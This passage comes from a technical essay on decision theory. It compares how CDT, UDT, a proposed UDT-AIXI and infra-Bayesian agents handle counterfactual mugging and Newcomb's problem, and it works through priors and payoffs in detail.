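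Policy selection also does not stop a CDT agent from giving in to the blackmailer in a variant called retro blackmail. Here the researcher makes the prediction from a stolen copy of the AI's original source code, and the AI can modify itself after the theft. A CDT agent sees no reason to make itself refuse, because changing itself now cannot cause the stolen copy to behave differently. Depending on how one draws the causal links, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

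A similar limit applies to commitments in counterfactual mugging. According to LessWrong, if Omega bases its prediction on a scan of the agent, a CDT agent will agree to pay if asked before the scan but refuse if asked afterward, even if it has not yet learned how the coin landed. The contract that AIXI would sign therefore helps only if Omega's payment can still depend on the signature.

To refuse the retro blackmailer, the AI has to treat itself and the stolen copy as one algorithm, so that whatever it decides, the copy decides too. This is Dai's idea of a logical consequence, and it is hard to make precise. In one attempt by Soares and Fallenstein, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is to lose nothing. There is a proof that refusing leads to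 this outcome and none that paying does, so the agent refuses.

The procedure can fail because a false statement implies everything. If an algorithm always returns "low", one can prove that it does not return "medium". It then follows vacuously that if it returned "medium", it would get the best outcome on the list, so the procedure may recommend "medium". Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory way to reason about what would happen if an algorithm returned something it does not return. UDT needs this kind of reasoning to connect paying on tails with being paid on heads, and Dai's mathematical intuition module presupposes it.

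### The card game

In the card game in *Embedded Agency*, Alice has to hide her low cards to keep her high ones secret. Her card is equally likely to be high or low. She shows or hides it, then her opponent, Bob, states his probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He cannot see Alice, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

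If Alice shows a low card, Bob states a probability of 0 that her card is high, and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob states a probability of 1 when she hides her card, and she loses a dollar. If she always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and states ½, so she loses 25 cents whichever card she has.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
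|---|---|---|---|
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show both | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide both | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Before the draw, Alice's best policy is to hide the card whether it is high or low. Once she has seen a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents, just as paying Omega costs $100 on tails. In return, the policy saves her 75 cents in the branch where the card is high.

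The result holds whatever the odds. If the card is high with probability *h*, hiding both cards costs Alice *h*² on average and each of the other policies costs her *h*, which is larger for any *h* between 0 and 1. Bob only has to know what sort of player Alice is, which a regular opponent might know without supernatural powers. Alice plays just once, so she cannot justify hiding a low card by its effect on her reputation in later rounds.

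### A version of AIXI that does not update

In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter listed counterfactual mugging among several decision problems that AIXI handles badly, and suggested that someone write up a "UDT-AIXI" to fix them. The commenter expected this to be straightforward. UDT-AIXI would combine UDT1.1 with a universal prior over programs, and score each strategy by the expected reward in all the worlds that contain the agent.

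The discussion did not give a formula, but in the notation already used for AIXI, the proposal amounts to something like this:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(q, \pi)$$

Here π is a policy, *q* is a world program and *R*(*q*, π) is the agent's reward in that world if it follows π. Unlike the sum in AIXI's formula, this one includes programs that contradict the agent's history. The agent uses its history only at the end, to look up what π* prescribes for it.

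The programs are different as well. Hutter's programs receive the agent's actions from outside, whereas these contain the agent. To find out whether a program does, the proposal tests whether the course of the world would change if the agent followed a different strategy. The world in which Omega's coin lands heads passes this test, because Omega's prediction varies with the strategy. With weight on both sides of the coin and no competing considerations, UDT-AIXI pays. (Searching over policies while keeping Hutter's programs is a different proposal, since those programs receive only the actions that the agent really takes.)

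The commenter who proposed the idea also saw a problem with it. A single world may contain several instances of the agent that follow the same strategy but observe different things and receive different rewards. It is unclear how to value such a world, and the answer can decide whether the agent pays. Suppose that on tails Omega makes 400 copies of the agent and asks half of them for $100 each, while on heads there is only one agent, which can win $10,000. If the value of a world is the total reward in it, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $20,000 = −$5,000. If it is the average reward per copy, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $4,975. AIXI avoids the question because it only adds up the rewards on its own input channel. The proposer wondered whether the concept of reinforcement learning breaks down here.

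Another participant had tried to write out UDT-AIXI and given up. One obstacle was that UDT-AIXI, like AIXI, would presumably be uncomputable, and it is hard to see how it could exist in a computable world. The proposer replied that this takes the idea too literally. UDT-AIXI would define what a given agent ought to do, and the actual agent could be an ordinary computable one that follows the definition as far as it can.

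But the definition then has to evaluate the agent from outside, which brings back the problem with false statements. Suppose the agent will choose action A. An ideal calculation with unlimited power can work this out, and can then derive that choosing B would have earned a billion dollars and choosing C a trillion. The proposer answered that an agent can use such a standard only from the inside, while it is still deciding. When asked how to formalise this, the proposer described how to pick out the worlds that depend on the agent's strategy, but that does not explain how to suppose that the agent does something it provably will not do.

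The same participant asked what UDT optimises. Once the programs and the utility function are fixed, each program has only one possible run and one utility, so nothing seems left to improve. The proposer compared this to the problem of free will: the laws of physics may determine what you will do, but you cannot decide what to do by consulting them. This is a reasonable account of how deciding feels to the agent. The other participant objected, however, that the proposed definition looks at the agent from outside, where its choice is already determined. AIXI avoids the problem because an action is an input to a program, and running the program on a different input is an ordinary calculation. UDT-AIXI gives up this clear meaning of "what if" so that it can consider worlds that respond to the agent's policy.

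### A predictor who rewards refusal

Even if these difficulties had solutions, an updateless agent would pay Omega only if its prior favoured doing so. If No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, has prior probability *p* and Omega has the rest, the limit for paying is the one already given: *p* must be just under one third or less. (A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* put the limit at 9/29, or about 0.31, by counting the $100 payment as if it were $1,000.)

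A conditioning agent that meets Omega can ignore No-mega, because it knows which of them it has met. An updateless agent has to consider both, because its policy for responding to Omega also affects what No-mega pays it in worlds where Omega never appears. Most worlds contain neither being and add the same amount to the expected reward of paying and of refusing. The agent may therefore pay even if it considers Omega extremely unlikely, provided that No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega.

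Commenters defended paying in several ways. One pointed out that the outcome depends on exactly what No-mega asks, because a policy can pay Omega when the agent has never heard of No-mega and refuse when it has. The two beings conflict only if they care about the same situation. Another commenter imagined Metanomega, who reverses No-mega's rule and rewards those who would pay. If Metanomega is about as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out, leaving only Omega's offer to consider. But the prior may not assign them similar probabilities.

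Some replied that No-mega is not part of the problem, and a commenter answered them with a dilemma. If the agent uses the prior it had before it knew which being it would meet, it has to account for No-mega. If it uses a prior that includes everything it has since learned, it knows that the coin landed tails and that paying only loses money. Nesov's figure of $4,950 comes from a prior that includes Omega's existence and honesty but not the result of the toss, even though the agent learns all three from the same conversation. A consistent updateless agent has to use its original prior, so it needs a value for *p*.

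Under a universal prior, *p* depends on the lengths of programs. In the simplest case, there is one program for Omega's world, including both results of the toss, and one for No-mega's. If the No-mega program is one bit longer, it has half the weight, so *p* is one third. Paying is then worth $3,300 and refusing is worth $3,333, so the agent refuses. If the No-mega program is two bits longer, *p* is one fifth, paying is worth $3,960 and refusing is worth $2,000, so the agent pays.

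Differences this small depend on the choice of universal prior. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, note that the standard constructions are equivalent up to multiplicative constants. A constant factor in the starting weights matters little for predicting a long sequence, because enough evidence outweighs it. But an updateless agent never uses evidence to change the relative weights of Omega and No-mega, so a factor of two can decide whether the agent pays.

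No-mega is not the only competitor. Paying simply loses $100 in worlds where a swindler, or a program that only prints text, makes Omega's speech. Write *w*<sub>O</sub>, *w*<sub>N</sub> and *w*<sub>S</sub> for the total weights of worlds with Omega, No-mega and a swindler. Paying is then the better policy when

$$4{,}950\,w_O > 10{,}000\,w_N + 100\,w_S$$

Without No-mega, the agent pays as long as swindlers have less than 49.5 times Omega's weight. A swindler's program would exceed that limit if it were just six bits shorter than Omega's, since it would then have 64 times the weight, and printing a speech takes less code than predicting an agent. A long record of honest dealing in the agent's history would help, because a swindler's program would have to reproduce the record. It would not reduce the weight of No-mega, whose world only has to refer to that history, not contain it. The universal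 prior is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate these total weights, and UDT-AIXI might refuse to pay Omega even without having updated on anything.

### What the earlier self has to foresee

*Embedded Agency* raises the broader objection that doing what one's earlier self would have committed to makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation.

An updateless agent can wait until Omega appears to work out what the best policy would have been. LessWrong describes a UDT agent as one that acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to consider them all beforehand. A comment under Dai's post explains this with a hypothetical creator who had enough time and computing power to write down the best output for every possible input. The agent should return the output the creator would have written for the input it has received. In counterfactual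 mugging that output is "pay", because paying had the higher expected utility when the creator wrote the code.

Choosing a policy in advance requires a prior that already covers the situation. UDT-AIXI's prior covers every computable world, including those with any computable Omega, but only because the agent is uncomputable and can consider them all. A realistic agent is smaller than its world and sometimes has to think of possibilities that were not in its prior, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions for it.

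Someone who has never imagined a being that rewards people for what they would have done has no earlier probability for Omega or No-mega when Omega arrives. To apply UDT, they have to decide now what probabilities they would have given these beings if they had thought of them, and whether they should pay depends on those probabilities. An agent that puts No-mega at 30% should pay and one that puts it at 40% should refuse, but neither has an earlier belief to check its figure against.

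## The view that the answer depends on how the agent is told

An updateless agent needs the probability it assigned to Omega before Omega arrived, and under a universal prior that probability may not favour paying. Most discussions of counterfactual mugging don't address this problem. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a LessWrong thread, someone who had noticed it asked why so many people say that UDT pays. The reply was that a thought experiment normally specifies the agent's prior over worlds. Whoever poses the problem therefore decides what the agent believes about Omega, and the agent only has to choose whether to pay.

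AIXI's formula fixes its prior, and everything else it knows, including the terms of the mugging, must come from its history. Some people therefore doubt that "AIXI refuses to pay" is a well-defined claim, since whether it pays depends on what it has observed and which programs are still consistent with those observations.

### Programs and worlds

The reader who asked Dai why AIXI refuses raised this doubt in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?* Another commenter pointed out that the reader had once accepted the usual verdict, but the reader was no longer sure of it. The two-environment model did not remove the doubt.

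The reader's argument starts from how theorists present the problem to agents other than AIXI. They write it directly into the agent's beliefs, in whatever terms the agent uses to think about the world. The agent then knows about Omega, the coin and both payoffs, and its observation of the coin is a separate step. AIXI can learn about the problem only through a sequence of observations, and it would be very hard to convey the same knowledge that way.

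AIXI's hypotheses also have the wrong form for Nesov's problem. The worlds in that problem contain a coin, a predictor and facts about what the predictor would do. A program in AIXI's prior only has to print the right observations and rewards, and need not represent a coin. The two-environment model assumes one program per world, so observing "tails" in that model eliminates both the heads program and the heads world.

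With a universal prior, many programs print "tails" followed by Omega's request. In some, a swindler poses as Omega, and others simply store the speech. Among the programs that do contain Omega, some compute only what happens on tails, while others simulate both branches but print only what the agent perceives on tails.

Observing "tails" eliminates none of these programs. When the coin lands tails, a program that simulates both branches receives AIXI's choice to pay or refuse as input. It can use that choice as Omega's prediction in its simulation of heads. It would then be a complete model of counterfactual mugging that fits everything AIXI has seen.

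The reader concluded that AIXI's response depends on how the weight is distributed among the "tails" programs. It is unclear what distribution would show that someone had properly explained the problem to AIXI. Observing tails cannot be enough, because nobody who tosses a coin and sees tails feels any urge to hand over $100. The reader suggested that the programs that model the problem properly might also imply paying, but did not say how. Another commenter thought the missing piece was AIXI's utility function rather than its uncertainty.

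### Three kinds of program for Newcomb's problem

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where LessWrong commenters have examined it in more detail. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects you to take only the opaque box, and is empty otherwise.

The commenter who proposed UDT-AIXI, in *does solomonoff always win*, already considered AIXI's answer to this problem unclear. The commenter thought it depends on how many programs make the reward depend on the action in one way or the other, and saw no reason to expect AIXI to take one box reliably. In 2014 several commenters argued the point at length, some holding that AIXI takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, and others that it takes one if it really knows what problem it is facing.

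In Hutter's definition of AIXI, each program receives the agent's actions on an input tape, as lecture slides from Czech Technical University's *Universal Learning* show, and AIXI runs every surviving program with each action in turn. One commenter who defended one-boxing first assumed that the programs receive no input and print the agent's actions as well as its perceptions. AIXI would then judge one-boxing only by the programs that print "one box" next. If Omega is reliable, nearly all of those go on to print a reward of a million dollars, so AIXI would take one box. The commenter accepted the correction but thought it made no difference to the argument.

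It does make a difference, because a program in which the box is already full now counts in favour of taking both. The two sides went on to argue about three kinds of program:

| What the program does | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has the opaque box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Has the opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Sets the contents by the action it receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

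Only the third kind, which we can call linked programs, favours taking one box. Linked programs don't need to dominate for one box to be better, although the commenters argued about which kind would. Let *f*, *e* and *l* be the shares of the weight held by programs with a full box, programs with an empty box and linked programs. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000(*f* + *l*). Taking both is worth 1,001,000*f* + 1,000*e* + 1,000*l*, which equals 1,000,000*f* + 1,000 because the shares add up to one. One box is better whenever *l* exceeds one thousandth.

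A factor of a thousandth corresponds to about ten bits of program length. With one linked program and one rival, AIXI would take one box if the linked program were nine bits longer, and both boxes if it were ten bits longer. One commenter who favoured one-boxing guessed that the link would take fewer than a hundred bits. If it took close to a hundred, AIXI would take both boxes unless its observations favoured the linked program by about ninety bits.

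### Watching a thousand other players

A defender of two-boxing proposed a way to inform AIXI. Omega explains the rules and sets out AIXI's boxes. Before AIXI chooses, it watches Omega play the same game with 1,000 other agents. Each time, AIXI sees Omega fill the opaque box or leave it empty, then watches the player come in, hear the rules, choose and open the box. Some players take one box and others take both, and Omega predicts all of them correctly. AIXI's own boxes stay in view throughout, and nobody touches them.

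Both sides agreed that AIXI would notice the pattern. If the players' choices look random, recording them takes about 1,000 bits, and recording the contents of the boxes separately takes another 1,000. A program that derives both from a common source saves the second 1,000 bits, so the universal prior gives it far more weight.

They disagreed about what this implies for AIXI's own box. The demonstration's proposer took it to show that Omega studies the players and predicts what they will do. AIXI, having seen as much of the players as Omega has, should learn to predict them too. The same model then implies that Omega has already predicted AIXI and that AIXI's box is already full or empty. A program that linked the box's contents to AIXI's action would need an extra instruction to read one particular entry on the action tape when it reached that box. This would describe retrocausation, in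 which a choice changes a box that Omega filled earlier, and a shorter program without the instruction would fit everything AIXI had seen.

The other side argued that AIXI's beliefs are just the weights of its programs. If it gives substantial weight to programs that pay $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, it thinks Omega may well be wrong, so it is not yet convinced that it is in Newcomb's problem. By definition, "enough evidence" means enough for the programs that link action and prediction to outweigh the others. AIXI has such programs because it considers every computable one. A person can understand Newcomb's problem, and some of AIXI's programs contain simulated minds at least as capable as a person's.

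This side also offered several ways for a program to link the prediction to the action with little added code. The program could contain the prediction and run forever without output if the action differed, which would take only a few bits. It could also leave the contents of the box undetermined until AIXI opened it, then compute them from the laws of physics and the action. One commenter denied that linked programs involve retrocausation. In a deterministic universe, if you take one box, the universe must have started in a state that would lead you to do so, and a predictor could have read that state. AIXI does something similar when it gives a program a tape with the whole list of actions before the program runs.

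The defender of two-boxing answered that Hutter's programs cannot let an action affect anything AIXI perceives before it acts. If a record of the action existed from the beginning, Omega would have to be able to read it while AIXI could not. The reply was that the box is opaque, so the problem already hides the relevant fact from AIXI. But this does not explain why the program should make an exception for this box and this action.

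The case for two-boxing is stronger for the demonstration itself. None of the 1,000 games includes a choice by AIXI, so they provide no evidence for a program that links AIXI's action to its box over an otherwise identical program that does not. AIXI therefore starts its own game with the linked program still penalised for any extra length the link requires. The link might add little length if the shortest account of the other games were a general rule that the contents match whatever the player does, because that rule would cover AIXI too. It would add much more if the shortest account were a detailed model of how Omega thinks.

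The complaint about retrocausation is weaker. AIXI weights programs only by their length and their fit with its history, so causes need not come before effects inside a program, as long as the program prints its outputs in the right order.

The argument from definition has a gap as well. Suppose AIXI expects the opaque box to be empty, takes both boxes, and finds that it is empty. AIXI has correctly predicted its reward, and it correctly believes that Omega foresaw its choice. It is wrong only about what it would have received for taking one box. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes this as a general feature of AIXI, which learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take. So whether AIXI "knows" that it is in Newcomb's problem depends on whether trusting Omega includes having the right belief about the action it rejects.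 A CDT agent can know every rule of the game and still take both boxes, so knowing the rules does not by definition entail taking one box.

### Learning from its own choices

AIXI could get evidence for the link by playing many times itself. In one proposed case, it lives in a house, earns a reward in every cycle when the house contains at least a dollar, and plays Newcomb's game repeatedly. It first takes both boxes and spends the money on a stronger door. While waiting for the door, it expects more cash to attract burglars, so it takes only one box and finds a million dollars in it. As its security improves, it sometimes wants a large sum and sometimes doesn't, and the contents always match its choice.

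Here a linked program does have an advantage. A program without the link has to specify the contents separately, which adds about one bit to its length each round if AIXI's choices follow no pattern that a program can reproduce. If the link takes a hundred bits, AIXI would start taking one box whenever it wants the million after about ninety rounds, because the linked program only has to come within nine bits of its rivals.

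The example works only because AIXI's wish for money varies. If it always wanted more money and was convinced from the start that it should take both boxes, it would find the opaque box empty every time. A short program in which the box is always empty would fit that history perfectly, and AIXI would never have observed what happens when it takes one box.

The defender of two-boxing objected that a repeated game is a different problem, partly because it gives the agent a chance to commit itself, and that an agent that sometimes doesn't want the million isn't facing Newcomb's problem. The linked program would also have to recognise each new round and read the right entry on the tape, perhaps the fifth action and then the sixty-seventh. This adds to the program's length only once, while the saving recurs every round. The objection that a repeated game is a different problem is harder to answer,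 and it leaves AIXI's behaviour in a single game dependent on its earlier experience and on the universal machine that defines its prior, which is more or less what the doubters had claimed.

### AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

People who take one box usually explain Omega's success by a common cause, their way of thinking, which determines their choice and which Omega studied. For AIXI, the common cause would be its own formula, which is uncomputable, so no program in its prior can run it.

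A commenter under Dai's post used this to argue that AIXI misunderstands Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by copying AIXI and running the copy. AIXI can model the copy only with computable programs, but the copy is uncomputable, so every model is wrong. For the same reason, AIXI cannot find itself in the universe.

Limiting AIXI to a finite amount of computation does not help, because the limited agent still has to run all of its hypotheses, which makes it far larger than any of them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that such an agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". She compared the problem to the paradoxes of self-reference in logic.

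The reader who had doubted the verdict on AIXI replied that nobody has to interpret a program as a model of the copy. A program cannot calculate what AIXI will do, but it receives AIXI's actions and can use them wherever the scenario requires them. A linked program for Newcomb's problem does this, using the action in place of the prediction. The other commenter admitted oversimplifying and agreed that AIXI's behaviour depends on how one specifies both the problem and AIXI.

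Having no true hypothesis also doesn't always lead to bad predictions. *does solomonoff always win* compares a universal predictor, which uses the same kind of prior as AIXI, with a human in several games. In the first, each player states a probability for the next bit of a sequence and scores the logarithm of the probability given to the bit that appears. The human can never get ahead by more than a fixed amount, even if no program generates the sequence. In another, each player must call out 0 or 1 and wins or loses a dollar each time. A sequence that always does the opposite of what the universal predictor says makes it lose every round. If one person always says 0 and another always says 1, one wins whenever the other loses, so at any point at least one of them has not lost money overall. The universal predictor does badly here because the game forces it to choose, as Omega's games also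 do. But Omega isn't trying to outwit AIXI, so the comparison shows only that AIXI's optimality has limits.

Omega has the opposite problem, because it must predict an agent that no computer can run. A commenter under Dai's post thought that this made the case hypothetical, since Omega could never fully understand AIXI's thinking. In the 2014 discussion, the defender of two-boxing replied that Omega doesn't need to run the formula. Omega can reason that AIXI will take both boxes whether it thinks the opaque box is full or empty, and so leave the box empty. This prediction is sound if linked programs have less than a thousandth of the weight, but may be wrong otherwise.

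Another participant described a simpler Omega that simulates the agent for a limited time and fills the box only if the simulated agent definitely takes just one box. To simulate AIXI, this Omega has to simulate AIXI simulating Omega, and so on, until it runs out of time. AIXI has no time limit, so it predicts that Omega will run out of time and leave the box empty, and it takes both boxes. The participant remarked that one could see this as a penalty for being too smart.

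In counterfactual mugging, AIXI's absence from its own hypotheses matters when the coin lands heads. On tails, a program that simulates both branches can read AIXI's decision from the action tape. On heads, the tape does not record that decision, and no program can compute it by running AIXI. A program could still store the right answer as a single bit and pay $10,000 or nothing accordingly. But the bit would be the same whatever policy AIXI considered, so the reward it pays would not depend on the policy.

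### Why the mugging is less open than Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, AIXI's choice really does depend on the weights. We can apply the same analysis to the programs that survive after Omega reports tails:

| What the program describes | Reward for paying | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Omega, with only the tails branch worked out | −$100 | $0 |
| Omega, with both branches worked out | −$100 | $0 |
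| A swindler, or a stored speech | −$100 | $0 |
| Someone who pays AIXI $10,000 later if it hands over $100 | +$9,900 | $0 |

The first three rows are the same because a program affects AIXI's choice only through the rewards it prints. Even a program that perfectly describes what Omega would have done on heads prints a loss of $100 if the coin lands tails and AIXI pays. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, however AIXI weights these programs.

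Only the fourth kind of program can make AIXI pay, and it would need just over 1% of the weight to do so. But it describes an investment, which Nesov's stipulations rule out. If AIXI paid because of such a program and the $10,000 did not arrive when the program predicted, AIXI would eliminate the program.

Unlike in counterfactual mugging, the linked reward in Newcomb's problem arrives in the agent's own future. A linked program predicts that the opaque box will contain a million dollars if AIXI takes only that box, and AIXI can test this by doing so. If Omega is as reliable as the story says, the prediction is true, so one can argue that an AIXI that takes both boxes has been misinformed about the consequences of its options. In counterfactual mugging, the linked reward lies in the heads branch and AIXI never receives it after seeing tails, so an AIXI that expects to lose $100 by paying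 is right.

This also weakens the argument that "enough evidence" must by definition lead AIXI to the choice that wins. Suppose AIXI watches Omega make its offer to 1,000 other people, sees some of them win $10,000 on heads, and becomes as sure of Omega's honesty and skill as any reader of Nesov's post. AIXI may then understand the game well enough to predict every payment Omega makes, but this doesn't change the reward AIXI would get for paying after tails.

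The suggestion that programs which model the problem properly might imply paying makes sense for a different agent, one that has AIXI's prior and conditions on its observations, but values the money its counterparts receive anywhere inside a program, not just the rewards on its own input channel. Let *u* be the share of the surviving weight held by programs that simulate both branches and link them correctly. In those programs, paying loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads. In the rest, it only loses $100. Paying is worth 10,000*u* − 100, which is positive if *u* is above 1%. With one program of each kind, this agent would pay if the program that simulates both branches were up to six bits longer than the other, and refuse if it were seven bits longer.

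For that agent, the answer is undetermined until someone specifies the prior in detail. The commenter who pointed to the utility function was also largely right, because whether a surviving program describes the heads branch matters only if the agent's utility depends on what the program describes. The utility of Hutter's AIXI depends only on what the program outputs.

The way someone tells AIXI about the problem can still affect what it does if it changes the rewards AIXI expects. In the 2014 discussion, a commenter imagined explaining Newcomb's problem to AIXI in English. AIXI would first need long training in which it read descriptions of problems, answered them and received rewards. It would learn programs that connect a description and an answer to a reward, and these could reproduce any computable decision theory, depending on its training and its universal machine. The defender of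 two-boxing replied that such an agent would be taking an exam about Newcomb's problem rather than facing the boxes. An AIXI whose examiners had always rewarded the answer "pay" might likewise hand Omega $100, but because it expected another reward from the examiners.

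## The infra-Bayesian position: keep the value of the unseen branch

An agent can update on tails and still pay Omega if its update records what it stood to gain on heads. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, has an update rule of this kind. Like AIXI, an infra-Bayesian agent revises its beliefs after every observation. But it also carries forward a constant equal to the reward it expected from the branches it did not see, and adds this constant when it compares its options.

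The theory began with a different problem, which learning theorists call non-realizability. A learning agent's predictions are sure to improve only if one of its hypotheses is true, and the real world is usually too complex to match any hypothesis the agent can work with. In an AXRP interview with Filan, Kosoy described Omega as a special case of this problem. An agent cannot fully predict a being that is predicting it, so none of the agent's complete descriptions matches a world with Omega in it.

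### A hypothesis as a set of distributions

Suppose the world is an infinite sequence of bits where every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. An ordinary hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and any computable probabilities the agent chooses may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions. Here the set contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in the set, so the agent can learn the rule for the even bits without guessing at the odd ones.

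These sets are convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. For a single coin, a convex set is an interval of probabilities for heads, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

The agent has no probabilities for the members of a set, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, so it cannot average over them. It finds the lowest expected reward each policy gets under any member, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. Aryal and colleagues illustrate the rule with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change unpredictably at every step. In the worst case the arms pay 0.3 and 0.4 on average, so the agent pulls the second.

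An infra-Bayesian agent can have many such hypotheses, and it gives them prior weights in the usual way. The value of a policy is the weighted average of its worst-case expected rewards, one from each hypothesis. Because the worst case is taken over expected rewards and not over individual outcomes, the agent treats a coin as fair if it is fair in every member of a set.

### What the update has to keep

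Diffractor (Appel's name on the forum) and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explain why such an agent cannot simply condition each distribution in the set. Suppose one distribution gave the latest observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. If the agent conditions both and rescales each to a total of one, it loses the fact that the first gave the observation fifty times the probability. To keep that information, the agent leaves them unscaled, with total weights of 0.5 and 0.01.

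Even with these weights, the agent may depart from its earlier plan. In the post's example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two worlds it is in, Copy or Reverse Heads. In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

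Before the toss, always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent plans to say "tails" every time because that policy's worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for naming the side that came up. If the coin then lands heads, which had probability 0.5 in both worlds, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. An agent that considered only the heads branch would now be indifferent between the two answers, even though it had planned to say "tails".

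The difference comes from the tails branch, which was already worth 0.5 to the agent in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. When the agent adds these amounts back, "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0.5, as before. Doing well in Reverse Heads matters more because the tails branch contributes less there.

In general, after observing *o*, the agent gives action *a* the value

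$$V(a) = \min_{e \in H} \left[ P_e(o)\, R_e(o, a) + c_e \right]$$

*H* is the hypothesis and *e* one of its members. *P<sub>e</sub>*(*o*) is the probability that *e* gave to the observation, *R<sub>e</sub>*(*o*, *a*) is the expected reward in the observed branch if the agent takes action *a*, and *c<sub>e</sub>* is the expected reward that *e* contributed from all the other branches. The expression in brackets is the value that a whole policy had under *e* before the observation, split into the part the agent can still affect and the part it cannot. The ranking of actions therefore stays the same as in the original plan, a property called dynamic consistency. (The full rule also rescales the results, but in the same way for every action.)

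To calculate *c<sub>e</sub>*, the agent needs to know its reward function and what it would have done in the other branches, neither of which Bayes' rule requires. A comment under *Belief functions and decision theory*, the 2020 post that applies the theory to decision problems, adds that after an update the agent generally no longer has a plain set of distributions, because each member comes with a weight and a constant.

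If a hypothesis has only one member, the constant doesn't affect what the agent does, because it adds the same amount to the value of every action. The agent then behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

### Two environments for one Omega

For counterfactual mugging, the agent needs a hypothesis with two environments, one for each prediction Omega could have made. In environment A, Omega has predicted that the agent will pay on tails, so it gives $10,000 on heads. In environment B, Omega has predicted that the agent will refuse, so it gives nothing on heads. The coin is fair in both. Neither environment has to depend on the agent's policy, because the prediction in each is fixed from the start.

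Omega is never wrong, so refusing on tails must be impossible in A, and paying on tails must be impossible in B. Kosoy and Appel express this by giving the agent an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever does what the environment has ruled out. The agent judges each policy by the environment in which it does worst, and an environment with an infinite reward is never the worst, so Nirvana gives the agent no reason to try to defy Omega.

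| | Environment A (payment predicted) | Environment B (refusal predicted) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, before the toss | 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950 | infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse, before the toss | infinite | $0 | $0 |
| Pay, after tails | 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 | infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse, after tails | infinite | 0.5 × $0 + $0 = $0 | $0 |
| Pay, after tails, with weights and constants dropped | −$100 | infinite | −$100 |
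| Refuse, after tails, with weights and constants dropped | infinite | $0 | $0 |

When the coin lands tails, A keeps a weight of 0.5 and gains a constant of $5,000, half of the $10,000 it would have paid on heads. B keeps the same weight, with a constant of zero. Paying is still worth $4,950 and refusing is still worth nothing, so the agent pays. It would have refused if it had conditioned each environment in the ordinary way, as in the last two rows. Kosoy called the mugging a perfect example of how updating each distribution separately makes an agent disagree with its own best plan.

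The constant in A is $5,000 whether the agent pays or not. This constant still favours paying because the agent's action decides which environment is the worst case. If the agent pays, B gives an infinite reward, so the worst case is A, with its $5,000. If the agent refuses, A gives the infinite reward, so the worst case is B, where the agent gets nothing. The hypothesis needs both environments because an agent that believed only in A would refuse, in the hope of an infinite reward.

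The agent knows that the coin landed tails, that it is about to lose $100, and that it will never receive the $5,000. It pays because its rule for comparing actions still includes the value that the heads branch had before the flip.

As in the original posts, the construction has one environment for each deterministic policy the agent could have. The posts keep rewards between 0 and 1 and do not allow negative constants, but shifting and scaling the dollar amounts, as for AIXI, satisfies both restrictions.

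The reward also does not need to be infinite. Suppose that proving Omega wrong on tails is worth *N* dollars. The worst case for paying is then the smaller of $4,950 and *N*/2, while the worst case for refusing is still zero. Any positive *N* is therefore enough to make the agent pay, and any *N* of at least $9,900 gives the same worst cases as an infinite reward. With no such reward, paying in B would lose $100 on tails, for an expected loss of $50, and the agent would refuse.

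### Why the coin has to be able to land tails

This method works only for problems that Kosoy and Appel call *pseudocausal*. In a pseudocausal problem, what happens to the agent may depend on what it would do in another branch, but only if that branch has nonzero probability.

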